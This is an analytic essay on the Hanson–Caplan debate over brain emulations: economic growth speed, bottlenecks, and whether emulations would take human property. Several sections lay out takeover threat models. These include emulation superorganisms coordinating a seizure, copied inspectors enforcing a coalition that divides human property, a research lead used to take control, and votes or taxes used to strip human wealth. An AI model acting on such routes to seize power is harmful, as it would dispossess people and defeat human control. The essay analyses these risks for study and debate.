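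In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that he had borrowed the words from his audiences, who complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans could "for a while" own most of the emulation economy and decide how to spend its surplus. He said he had given humans little space in the book because very little happens to them. Caplan found that bizarre, since by Hanson's own account humans would become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to religion and party politics.

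Hanson and Caplan disagree partly about words, but also about how much power ownership gives. Caplan assumes that owners are ultimately in charge. When a commenter on Caplan's review assumed something similar, Hanson told him to consider how much control stockholders have over public companies today. Shareholders would have even less control over fast emulated managers, who could plan for months while a human shareholder slept.

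They also disagree about how much humans would own. Caplan later checked five random pages of the book, and Hanson answered him in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias. Hanson estimates that the fraction of income humans control would slowly fall. Caplan estimates that humans would hold 100 per cent of wealth throughout, because emulations would be slaves and own nothing. He expects investors to copy the most docile, robot-like people they can find, and he doubts that emulations would be conscious. In another post for Econlib (2016), he wrote that humans would be "fabulously rich and safe" on those assumptions. Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots and that Caplan had cited no research to the contrary. In 2008, however, Hanson had allowed that docile minds might turn out to be the most productive.

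Hanson has the stronger argument in this exchange if emulations are faithful copies of capable people, as the scenario assumes. Some emulations would then probably win the right to own property, and humans would control less of the economy over time. Laws could also reduce the human share without a revolt. Hanson notes in the same post that taxes cannot discourage retired humans from working. Economists usually prefer taxes that don't discourage work, so retired humans would be a convenient group to tax.

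### The limits Hanson sets

Caplan predicted in an Econlib assessment (2016) of Hanson's scenario that emulations with human-like minds would probably do terrible things to the first humans they met, because a small risk in each emulated generation adds up to a large one over a human lifetime. Hanson did not dispute that these risks add up, but replied that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could give. He calls comfortable retirement "a reasonable hope" in *The Age of Em*, and he insisted that this is very different from telling people not to worry. In 2012 he had also declined to call a war between humans and robots impossible.

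Hanson's forecast is also limited to what is likely if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, as he explains in a passage of the book that Caplan quotes on Econlib. He usually assumes competitive markets and light regulation. He considers the fate of humans harder to predict than that of emulations, because humans would be marginal to the new economy.

Hanson also limits this hope to the emulation era, which he expects to last only a year or two. After that he expects something else to happen, "I know not what".

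## The case that growth could not be that fast

Hanson's picture of a rich retirement assumes an economy that doubles about once a month. Caplan calls this the "single craziest claim" in *The Age of Em*. In a summary of his views on Econlib, he predicted that the world economy would never double in a year, much less in a month, whatever happens with AI. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate, and output would still take about a decade to double at that pace.

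### Caplan's bottlenecks

Hanson bases his estimate of monthly doubling partly on extrapolation from past growth modes and partly on how fast machines can copy themselves. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If other machines made the remaining parts as quickly, a printer could copy itself in a week. If those parts took ten times as long, it would need five weeks. Hanson concludes that existing manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months.

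In his first review on Econlib, Caplan grants that the printer argument has "superficial appeal", but he thinks hundreds of bottlenecks would slow a whole economy, and that zoning rules alone might be enough to slow it. He expects Hanson to reply that the emulation economy would start wherever the law is friendliest, but he argues that even the friendliest governments have plenty of rules, especially for technologies that threaten the people in power. He also expects natural resources and good locations to run short, and things to go wrong. If emulations turned out to be bad at any crucial task, he adds, humans would have to do it at human speed.

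In an exchange on Econlib, Hanson answered that one could have used the same argument to rule out farming and industry. Such obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He accepts that regulation and other obstacles could delay the emulation economy too, and says his book is mainly about what happens afterwards. He also thinks cities and nations would have a strong incentive to clear these obstacles, since the first to do so might quickly dominate the world.

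Caplan replied that monthly doubling would mean overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since large, rapid changes run into more obstacles than small, slow ones. Suppose that a power station takes a year to approve and build. If the economy doubles every 15 years, demand grows by about 5 per cent in that time, which planners can easily allow for. If it doubles every month, demand grows 4,096-fold, so planners would have to order thousands of stations for each one they currently needed. The farming economy didn't have this problem because it took about 900 years to double.

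A reader replied to Caplan that emulations would also handle politics and organisation at 1,000 times human speed. That would shorten the wait for a permit if emulations both applied for it and granted it. Concrete would still take as long to set, and human voters and courts would still take as long to make any decisions they kept for themselves.

### What three growth modes can support

Caplan puts the chance that emulations would lead to monthly doubling at no more than one in a million. He argues that almost all fantastic claims are false, so anyone who makes one needs overwhelming evidence. He predicts that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would side with him. Hanson suspects that Caplan is relying on intuition and would have been just as dismissive of manned flight in 1850. Caplan replies that manned flight already existed in 1850, and that predicting an invention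 is very different from predicting that it will quickly transform society.

A probability of one in a million is hard to defend given the historical record. By Hanson's figures, growth has twice become at least 60 times faster, and nobody living before either change had grounds to expect it. But the record supports little more than the possibility of another large jump, and Hanson himself calls the extrapolation "only a weak clue". It doesn't show that emulations would cause such a jump, and two or three rough ratios aren't enough to tell whether the economy would double in a month or a year.

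The same history also gives some idea of how often growth meets new bottlenecks. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reckon that growth has become about 30 times faster since the farming era began, and that one major bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped growing in step with output. From this they estimate the chance of meeting another as 1 − 1/(1 + x/1.5), where x is the number of further tenfold increases in the growth rate. For one tenfold increase, the chance is 40 per cent. For Hanson's jump, from a doubling time of 15 years to one of a month, x is about 2.3 and the chance is 60 per cent. One past event is a very weak basis for either figure, but anyone who extrapolates from past growth to a jump like Hanson's should probably also expect a new bottleneck to interrupt it.

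### When slow tasks hold back fast ones

Caplan's point about the crucial task that emulations do badly has a formal version in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones. They model output as the result of many tasks, where more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. Cheaper architects' drawings, for example, do not produce many more houses if bricklaying stays the same. As some tasks become cheap, spending shifts to the others, and growth comes to depend on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. This effect is called Baumol's cost disease. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

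The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. At zero, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and anything below one makes them complements. Suppose 95 per cent of tasks speed up a thousandfold and the other 5 per cent do not speed up at all. If workers and machines stay at their present tasks, output is multiplied by

(0.95 × 1000^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.05)^(σ/(σ−1))

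If they can move to the slow tasks once the fast ones need less of their time, the multiple is

(0.95 × 1000^(σ−1) + 0.05)^(1/(σ−1))

| Elasticity σ | Workers and machines stay put | They move to the slow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 59 |
| 0.7 | 220 | 370 |

None of these multiples comes close to 1,000. At an elasticity of 0.3, an economy that doubled every month would reach its ceiling within two months if nobody could change tasks and within six if everybody could. After that, growth would depend on improvements in the slow 5 per cent. The right-hand column is optimistic for an economy growing that fast, since someone who took six months to retrain as an electrician would finish after the economy had reached its ceiling.

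The figure of 0.3 comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper by Jones and Tonetti (2026) that applies this reasoning to American data. They find that machines have improved at automated tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at the remaining tasks, and that most past productivity growth came from automating more tasks. If historical patterns continue, growth in their model reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth nears 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

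These projections depend on an estimate of how many tasks firms automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti obtained by asking ChatGPT. If firms automated tasks half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people across American business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The projections also assume that machines take over tasks gradually. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written in reply, predicts that automation will come much sooner and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Emulations would depart even further from the historical pattern, because they could take over nearly all mental work as soon as they were cheap enough. Jones (2026) accepts in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth would accelerate once machines had taken over the vast majority of the "weak links".

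If emulations left a slow 5 per cent, it would probably consist of physical work, natural processes and jobs that the law reserves for humans. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour could keep a role even with unlimited computing power, if there were at least one essential physical task that machines could never do. Such a task is hard to name for emulations. An emulated electrician knows how to rewire a house and lacks only a body with good hands, so the bottleneck looks temporary, though it could still last through many doublings of the economy.

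Research might limit growth for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most research an economy could do with unlimited computing if some research tasks still needed humans. If 5 per cent of tasks needed them and σ was 0.3, the limit would be about 72 times what the human researchers could do alone. Emulations might remove this limit by doing the human tasks themselves, but another would remain if people have already found the easy ideas. Aghion and colleagues write that AI could then solve a problem with the researchers but would not change which ideas are left to find.

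### The case for very fast growth

Many economists and AI researchers expect a large acceleration, but most expect a much slower one than Hanson does. "Explosive growth" in this literature means growth above 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, output doubles in a little over two and a half years. Erdil and Besiroglu write that Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report, tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 per cent, assuming that sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They consider it about as likely as not on a similar assumption.

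Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument is that machine workers could restore a feedback loop that operated for most of history. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children, but an economy can build more machine workers as it grows. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would keep accelerating if doubling every input that investment can expand raised output by at least 60 per cent. Hanson's growth model assumes about 70 per cent, so growth in it would also accelerate if he included this feedback.

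*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that such forecasts are a trivial consequence of "knife-edge" conditions. In a simple growth model, output goes to infinity if returns to investment are slightly above a threshold, and growth fades if they are slightly below it. The model is indeed this sensitive, but feedback from research lowers the threshold, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of today's returns well above 60 per cent. They are less sure that returns would stay that high if land or energy became scarce.

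A second calculation assumes no new ideas. At 2023 prices, enough computing power to match a human brain cost perhaps $15,000, and an economy that invested a fifth of its output in machine workers and equipment could grow by 30 per cent a year. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing power, as some estimates suggest, the result no longer holds at those prices. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million machine workers, so the machine workforce might start out much smaller than the human one.

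"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" considers nine objections and judges each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. On regulation, it notes that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. To stop machine labour, governments would have to keep rules in force almost everywhere for decades while giving up enormous gains.

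If automation is slow, the last tasks to be automated would bring the largest gains, so even a steady pace could end in a burst of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu also think bottlenecks matter less than Jones and Tonetti do, largely because they expect plentiful inputs to replace scarce ones more easily. They consider elasticities from 0.45 to 0.87 plausible, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. In the right-hand column of the table, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the multiple from 59 to 370. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

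All this weakens Caplan's prediction that emulations would not even double the growth rate. It does not refute his claim that output will never double in a year, because annual growth of 30 per cent is well short of doubling, and it gives little support to the idea that output could double every month.

### How fast factories could copy themselves

Hanson's printer argument leaves out the plants that make the printer's plastic, motors and electricity, and the machinery inside those plants. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tries to count everything. He uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment and buildings each industry needs. He assumes that robots do all the work and calculates how fast the economy could grow by using its output to build more of itself.

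With 2017 production methods, output would double roughly every year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would still be "well under two years". If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months, and if the economy gave up fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years. Binder considers the 2017 methods a conservative assumption because firms designed them around expensive human workers. In part three of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of forum posts, he lets firms use more labour-intensive methods and cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and his central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months.

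Even four months is four times as long as the doubling time in Hanson's central forecast. But Caplan's "never" now looks too strong for physical goods, since Binder gets annual doubling without assuming any new technology beyond the machine workers. Binder measures output in tonnes and kilowatt-hours and does not convert it into GDP, the measure Caplan has in mind, because prices would change so drastically.

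The start would be slower than any of these figures, because the robots and the factories to build them do not exist yet. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise, but if robot production doubled every month, it would reach today's limit in five months.

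Binder also considers the case where humans still have to do one task in 20. The workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people, and he expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. They would have a little over four years if the economy doubled every year, but only a little over four months if it doubled every month, which illustrates Caplan's point about pace. Emulated engineers running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those four months as about 360 years, but they would still have to wait for physical tests.

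Doubling in weeks would probably require a different kind of manufacturing. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and describe three phases, in which AI first directs human labour, then runs machines that reproduce without human help, and finally builds things with atomic precision. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly asked, in a comment on Caplan's summary, what could stop molecular nanotechnology or very advanced biotechnology from doubling an economy's infrastructure in a year. Bacteria can double in under an hour, so fast reproduction is physically possible. But nobody has built an industrial economy that way, and emulations would have to develop the technology using ordinary factories. Monthly doubling is therefore more plausible at a later stage than at the start of the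 emulation economy.

### How many doublings the Earth has room for

Physical limits would affect how long fast growth could last more than whether it could start. Erdil and Besiroglu say in one passage that the sunlight reaching the Earth is about 1,100 times the energy people use, which allows ten doublings, and in another that people use 0.01 per cent of it, which allows thirteen. The second figure is closer, because the Earth intercepts about 170,000 trillion watts and humanity uses about 20 trillion. If energy use per unit of output stayed the same, an economy that doubled every month would need all the sunlight reaching the planet after thirteen months.

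The practical limit on energy would come sooner. Covering all land with solar panels that are 20 per cent efficient would capture at most 6 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. That would support about nine months of growth at one doubling a month, and workers would have to install half the panels in the ninth month. A tenfold improvement in energy efficiency would add a little over three months. Land would run out even sooner if its use grew in proportion to output. Towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for six doublings, or more if buildings get taller.

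Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that such limits are too distant to prevent growth of 30 per cent a year. An economy growing as fast as Hanson forecasts would reach them much sooner, but this does not rule out his forecast, because he expects the emulation era to last only a year or two.

### What slower growth would mean for humans

The table below compares three doubling times, assuming that a law takes two years to draft, pass and put into effect. In it, one household saves $1,000 a month until the economy has doubled four times. Another has lost its wages and needs $5,000 a month to live on. Each household's fund grows 1.8-fold every time the economy doubles, as it did for the couple who started with $100,000.

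| Doubling time | Doublings before the law takes effect | Time until energy use equals all sunlight on Earth | Saved during four doublings, before returns | Fund needed to live without wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 24 | 13 months | $4,000 | $6,250 |
| One year | 2 | 13 years | $48,000 | about $100,000 |
| Five years | 0.4 | 65 years | $240,000 | about $510,000 |

If the economy doubled every month, no ordinary legislature could respond in time. Rules on property, taxes or income support would have to be in place before the transition, or emulations would end up writing them. If it doubled every year, a parliament could pass a law, see its effects and amend it while the economy was still within a few doublings of its old size. If it doubled every five years, people could change careers, and workers in their forties could spend most of two decades saving.

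But slower growth would also make it much harder to live on a little capital. If wages collapsed at the start, the couple with $100,000 would become rich under monthly doubling and barely get by under annual doubling. With a doubling time of five years, their money would run out in less than two years. The extra time would help them only if their wages lasted, and slow growth does not guarantee that. In Hanson's growth model, wages fall with the price of computers, and the weak-link models allow emulations to take over desk jobs years before robots can build enough power stations.

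Slower economic growth would not make the emulations themselves run more slowly. At 1,000 times human speed, they would experience 5,000 years while the economy took five years to double. Although humans would have more calendar time to protect their position, emulations would have far more subjective time to decide whether to respect it.

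## The case that emulations would take human property

Caplan is confident that humans would stay rich and safe only because he expects firms to copy docile people. Hanson expects emulations to have ordinary human minds and hopes humans will retire in comfort, but Caplan thinks such emulations would probably turn on human owners. Besides a motive, emulations would need the power to take what humans own. The main argument that they would have it comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks copies of one mind could cooperate more closely than any human group.

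### Why emulations might want it

In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a 2016 summary of his views, Caplan writes that emulations would vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth but contribute nothing to the economy, living entirely off their property. Within a few emulation generations, emulations would develop "a radically separate identity and social network". Caplan considers these the preconditions for ugly group conflict, possibly genocide.

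Emulations on subsistence pay could easily resent handing much of it to human landlords and lenders. Caplan summed up Hanson's forecast as plenty for people and bare subsistence for robots. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* replied that this means plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, which is how Karl Marx expected capitalism to develop. Some emulations would know this argument because they would remember reading Marx. Humans also couldn't threaten to strike, since the economy would run just as well without them.

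Emulations could grow apart from humans quickly. At 1,000 times human speed, a generation of 25 subjective years lasts nine calendar days, so four generations pass in about five weeks. Suppose humans own everything at the start and their wealth grows 1.8-fold each time the economy doubles, as the couple's fund did. If the economy doubles every month, humans would still own nearly nine-tenths of the wealth after those five weeks. Emulations might therefore stop thinking of themselves as human while humans still had a great deal of property to take. Because generations are so short, even a small chance of conflict in each generation would soon add up.

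However, emulations need not follow one another in generations. A firm can restart a worker from her original scan, with her memories of human parents and friends intact. If firms did this often, many emulations would always feel close to humans, though the ties would be weaker if firms preferred to copy workers with decades of extra training. An emulation who had worked for a century since her scan might have a human sister who had aged five weeks. Caplan's argument also requires emulations to think of themselves as emulations first, whereas Hanson expects them to trust their own clans most.

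### Docile or ordinary minds

Caplan does not expect this conflict. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he concludes that docile emulations would pose no serious threat to humans, even in the long run.

In a later post, Caplan explains why he expects humans to keep control. Humans would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, and neither the public nor the courts would regard the copies as human. An employer could give a few dozen copies of a worker life-or-death incentives, see how much they achieved, and then demand as much from every other copy under threat of severe pain. Caplan compares emulations to farm animals bred for docility and sees little reason to fear organised rebellion.

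Hanson answers in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned expect good treatment as emulations or someone kills them against their will. Few people would volunteer if they expected to wake up as slaves. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than today's workers. But he notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that what we know about people today still helps us understand those men.

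In his reply to Hanson, Caplan argued that terror can motivate even complex work if the workers cannot quit. His example was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. The example shows that frightened people can be productive, but it is evidence against their docility, because docile workers would not need the threat of execution. Workers who did need it would have every reason to rebel if they saw a chance. Humans would be safe only if the most productive minds were also docile. Caplan himself says, in a passage Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, that the analysis depends on which people get emulated and that no standard academic theory answers that question.

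### How copies could act together

Hanson's reassurance depends partly on a coordination problem, since emulations who robbed humans might fear being robbed next. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a way around this problem. In a superorganism, related emulations are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Shulman is mainly concerned with the survival of human values, but such groups would also find it easier to seize property.

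Copies begin with the same values because they begin as the same file. Before relying on a mind, its makers could test copies of it exhaustively, put them in staged situations to see whom they betrayed, and observe the software directly as they made decisions. Experience would gradually change the loyalties of copies that kept running, so members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted after working briefly, and fresh copies of the tested version would replace them.

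Shulman gives several reasons why a person might accept this. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might see being deleted while last night's copy carries on as no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others might accept death for a cause, as soldiers do. Even someone who cared only about her own future selves would have reason to make them loyal to one another. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she does best if each of them cares about the other.

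Competition would then favour superorganisms. A superorganism could save a worker's state when she was rested and focused, start a copy for each short job, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour. It could also train thousands of copies in different ways and delete all but the best. Once wages had fallen to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid independent emulations for the computers they needed to stay alive.

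A country could ban superorganisms, but the ban might slow its economic growth. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the one that allows superorganisms doubles its output every three weeks while the other doubles every four. After a year, the first economy would be about 20 times as large as the second. Shulman expects countries that fall behind in this way to drop their bans or lose power to countries without them.

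Superorganisms would also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines an attack that would completely destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Self-interested individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies that it could replace as soon as it built new hardware. If its economy shrank to a tenth of its size and then doubled every month, it would recover in a little over three months. Hanson treated fearless soldiers as merely another form of cheap labour, but in Shulman's example even humans with a powerful defence might be unable to deter the attacker.

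A government could fill its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one tested mind. Shulman notes that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. Docile emulations would therefore not make every human safe, because an army of them might take other people's property if the few people who had trained it ordered it to.

The members of a superorganism would have little reason to fear one another, but rival superorganisms might fear each other. Shulman suggests that they could enforce treaties with joint inspection teams, each containing copies from every ruling group. The inspectors would run inside a program whose code everyone could check, and any of them could raise the alarm alone. They could send only short, public messages, and regularly resetting them to a saved state would keep them from passing on secrets. A coalition with such inspectors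 might agree to divide up human property and take nothing from one another. The same inspectors could instead enforce a treaty that protected humans. Shulman also recommends selecting and shaping the first emulations to be benevolent, before selection is left to competition.

### Hanson's answer to Shulman

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that older institutions already provide most of these gains. Farmers, for example, have long worked without any devotion to a group because they knew they could starve if their land did not produce enough. An emulation could likewise agree, before being copied, that the copy will start with certain resources and stop running when it can no longer pay for itself. Such deals would favour people who could accept them peacefully, but that requires much less selection than total loyalty to a superorganism.

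Hanson also doubts that loyalty is easy to achieve. In biology and in human organisations, teams and firms share values far more fully than nations do, which suggests that loyalty is harder to maintain at larger scales. Shulman seems to assume that a mind's values are stored in something like a small file that can be copied into every part of a large organisation. Hanson thinks values may be bound up with the rest of the mind and change as each part adapts to its own task. An organisation that kept deleting its workers and returning to one original version would lose much of what they had learned, because there may be no easy way to merge their separate skills into a single mind. Humans have also had a long time to evolve loyalty to their teams, so making them more loyal might make them less mentally agile.

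Hanson argues that people with identical values can still coordinate badly, and that even if shared values helped, a modest advantage would only make groups somewhat larger than they are now. Superorganisms would also need property rights to stop copies from other groups from robbing or enslaving them. Once those rights existed, applying them within each group would take little extra effort.

These are good objections to the idea that one superorganism would take over the whole economy. They are weaker against the danger to human property, because a coalition would only need to be strong enough to take that property. Hanson accepts that many workers in one line of work would be copies of the same highly trained emulation and would find it somewhat easier to coordinate. These workers could include soldiers and guards. His point about lost learning also applies least to them, because a guard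 who checks passes needs less originality than an engineer, and her employer may prefer her to forget what she saw. Uniform loyalty might therefore have the smallest drawbacks among the workers who determine who can seize property.

Even if emulations need property rights, they could protect contracts among themselves and still refuse to recognise human owners. Hanson argues that this exclusion would be costly because emulations and humans would share courts and banks. Copying makes his claim harder to defend, since a coalition that could copy reliable inspectors could set up new courts before closing the old ones to humans.

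### Whether law would still bind

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more general doubt in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He examines Hanson's view that future AIs would behave peacefully because people would design them to fit human social roles and the law would constrain them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson too quickly infers that AIs that fit into the economy would have human-like values. He also thinks Hanson too readily assumes that the law would still protect humans when AIs hold most of the "hard power", meaning the ability to get their way by force.

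Only part of this criticism applies to emulations. A faithful copy of a person begins with that person's values, so Hanson does not have to explain where human-like values would come from. But emulations would probably run the power stations, weapons and computer networks, and a court that ruled in a human's favour would depend on emulated police to enforce the judgment. Resembling humans would not make those police reliable if they resented the people they were protecting.

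A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson by comparing AIs to smart people. Smart people could defeat everyone else if they united, but they don't think of themselves as a group and have little to gain by forming one. Another reader replied that the result for humans might be much the same even if the AIs didn't unite, unless many of them reliably shared human interests. This reply has some force when applied to property, because if several clans fought over a human-owned data centre, the human could lose it whichever clan won.

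Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, focus on whether anyone can enforce property rights in computer time. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can, but expect it to be more destabilising if computer time is easy to steal. An intruder who took over a data centre could fill it with copies of herself and immediately have a workforce. The owner might still have legal title to the data centre while the intruder's copies used it. Widespread theft would also weaken the emulations' own property claims, and so reduce the shared interest in secure property that Hanson relies on.

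Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour developing emulation early and openly. Early emulations would run on slower processors, so their effects would be more gradual. Open-source software would be safer if the computers running it could be secured, but they warn that openness might be more dangerous if deep insecurity were unavoidable. Their case for an early start, like Hanson's, is much weaker if computer security is still poor when emulations arrive.

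According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 17*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's basic case in his book *Superintelligence* is that humans with capital would become very wealthy if property rights stayed secure. But Bostrom warns that if protection were imperfect and more capable machines kept finding ways to transfer wealth to themselves, humans might have to spend their capital early or use it up guarding what remained. At digital speeds, humans could lose their capital before they knew what was happening.

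Bostrom also describes how one group could gain enough power without persuading any rivals to join it. Emulated researchers might invent a much better form of AI, and they would work so fast that a lead of a few days could be enough to finish it and take control before anyone caught up. Other emulations would then be as exposed as humans. The leaders would lose their advantage, however, if stolen designs spread as fast as the research advanced.

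### Votes, taxes and inflation

If emulations could change the law, they might not need force to take human property. A reader of *Superintelligence 17* points out that many people want everyone to have a vote, almost everyone to be free to reproduce, and nobody to be able to buy an election. These aims are hard to reconcile when a rich person can pay for copies of himself, each with a vote. If a million emulations had the vote and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber eight billion humans after 13 months.

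A clan that only wanted votes could act much faster. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so processors that can run one emulation at 1,000 times human speed could instead run about a million at a thousandth of human speed. Each slow copy would experience a 24-hour polling day as about a minute and a half, long enough to mark a ballot. Every copy would still need its own memory, so the votes would not be free, but a rule of one vote per mind would effectively let a clan buy elections.

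Readers of *Superintelligence 18*, a later post in the same series, discuss giving one vote to each family of copies, however many members it has. The family would support its own members and share responsibility for their crimes. One objection is that copies diverge gradually, so the law would need a rule for when someone had changed enough to leave and claim a separate vote. The proposer suggests a yearly quota for such departures, tied to economic growth. Another reader doubts that the state could protect members from abuse if families were allowed to delete them. The scheme would also need an authority powerful enough to enforce it.

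Under that rule, Hanson's 1,000 or so dominant clans would have about 1,000 votes against billions of human ones, so emulations couldn't vote to take human property. But nearly all workers would be emulations with almost no say in government, and Hanson warned that this sort of segregation could lead to revolt. Denying emulations legal personhood, as one reader expects people to do, would make this problem worse.

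A legislature run by emulations could also tax away human wealth through what emulations would see as a modest tax. It could tax everyone's wealth at 1 per cent a year but measure the year in subjective time at 1,000 times human speed. Each calendar month would then contain 83 tax years, and the tax would take about 57 per cent of a human's fund every month. The couple's $100,000, which would otherwise grow by 80 per cent a month, would shrink by about 22 per cent a month and fall to about $5,000 after a year, even if they spent nothing. Emulations with savings would pay the same rate, but those who owned little would lose little and could vote to spend the revenue on hardware for themselves.

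Inflation would affect a narrower range of property. If prices doubled every month, a pension fixed at $5,000 a month would buy about $1.22 worth of goods after a year. A debt fixed in dollars would lose value just as fast, so emulations who had borrowed from humans to pay for their hardware would gain what the lenders lost. Humans could protect themselves by holding land and shares, or by lending on terms that rose with prices. They would need to act in advance, because emulated officials could plan and announce a new monetary policy while human lenders were asleep.

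*Superintelligence 18* does not treat theft or clever manoeuvring as a very large risk to humans with investments, but it gives no detailed reason. If humans and emulations held similar assets, many laws that took human property would hurt emulations too, and property-owning emulations would resist them. The danger is greater if humans hold most of the land and loans while emulations hold most of the votes.

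### What each side has to defend

Hanson's argument depends on human ownership remaining so closely tied to emulations' own contracts that emulations could not cancel it without endangering those contracts, even if they felt no love for humans. This must hold even early on, when humans own most of what could be taken. He must also defend the claim that loyal copies would not make a limited seizure easy to organise.

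Caplan's warning applies only if emulations are psychologically ordinary and also come to see humans as a separate group whose property they may take. His optimism is justified only if the most productive minds stay docile for thousands of subjective years and keep obeying humans in general, not just a few powerful owners. Shulman has to show that uniform loyalty is worth the resulting loss of skill and learning, at least for the soldiers, police and inspectors who would carry out or prevent a seizure.

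## The case for spreading ownership or income among humans

A couple with $100,000 in a fund could retire within a few months if the economy doubled every month. Their neighbours, with the same jobs but no savings, would lose the same wages and receive none of the new income. Humans as a group would own the capital, but that would not help people who own none of it. Hanson accepts this in Overcoming Bias' *Robots took most jobs insurance*, where he writes that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages and might starve without charity or insurance.

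### Who owns what

According to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. In 2023 the richest 1 per cent held 54 per cent of the public company shares that American households own. The next 9 per cent held 39 per cent, and the poorer half of the population held 1 per cent. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for public shares.

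Less wealthy people also tend to own property that would gain little value from automation. Smith, Zidar and Zwick found, in data up to 2016, that housing and pensions made up almost all the wealth of the bottom 90 per cent of Americans. Trammell and Patel doubt that ordinary houses would become much more valuable, because houses do not help make computers, robots or energy. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so very little of a house's price usually pays for the land itself.

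Still, the couple would need only $6,250 in their fund under monthly doubling. Someone who owned a median house outright would have enough even if she got only a tenth of its usual price. She would have to sell early and find somewhere cheap to rent, and tenants without savings would have nothing to sell.

The example also assumes a fund that covers the whole economy, but real funds may not cover all of it. Trammell and Patel note that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now, and small savers mostly cannot invest in these firms. If the firms that made the first emulations stayed private, an ordinary index fund might miss much of the growth.

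Gaps between countries might also become permanent. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import equipment and have underused workers operate it. Once machines replace workers, that advantage disappears. Trammell and Patel expect each country's relative income per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital it had at the start. Natural resources would help few countries, because they earn only about 5 per cent of world income and foreigners own some of them, including about half of South Africa's. Sharing capital equally within each country would not close the gap either. If one country had $200,000 of capital per person and another $5,000, residents of the first would still be 40 times as rich.

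### Would the gap keep widening?

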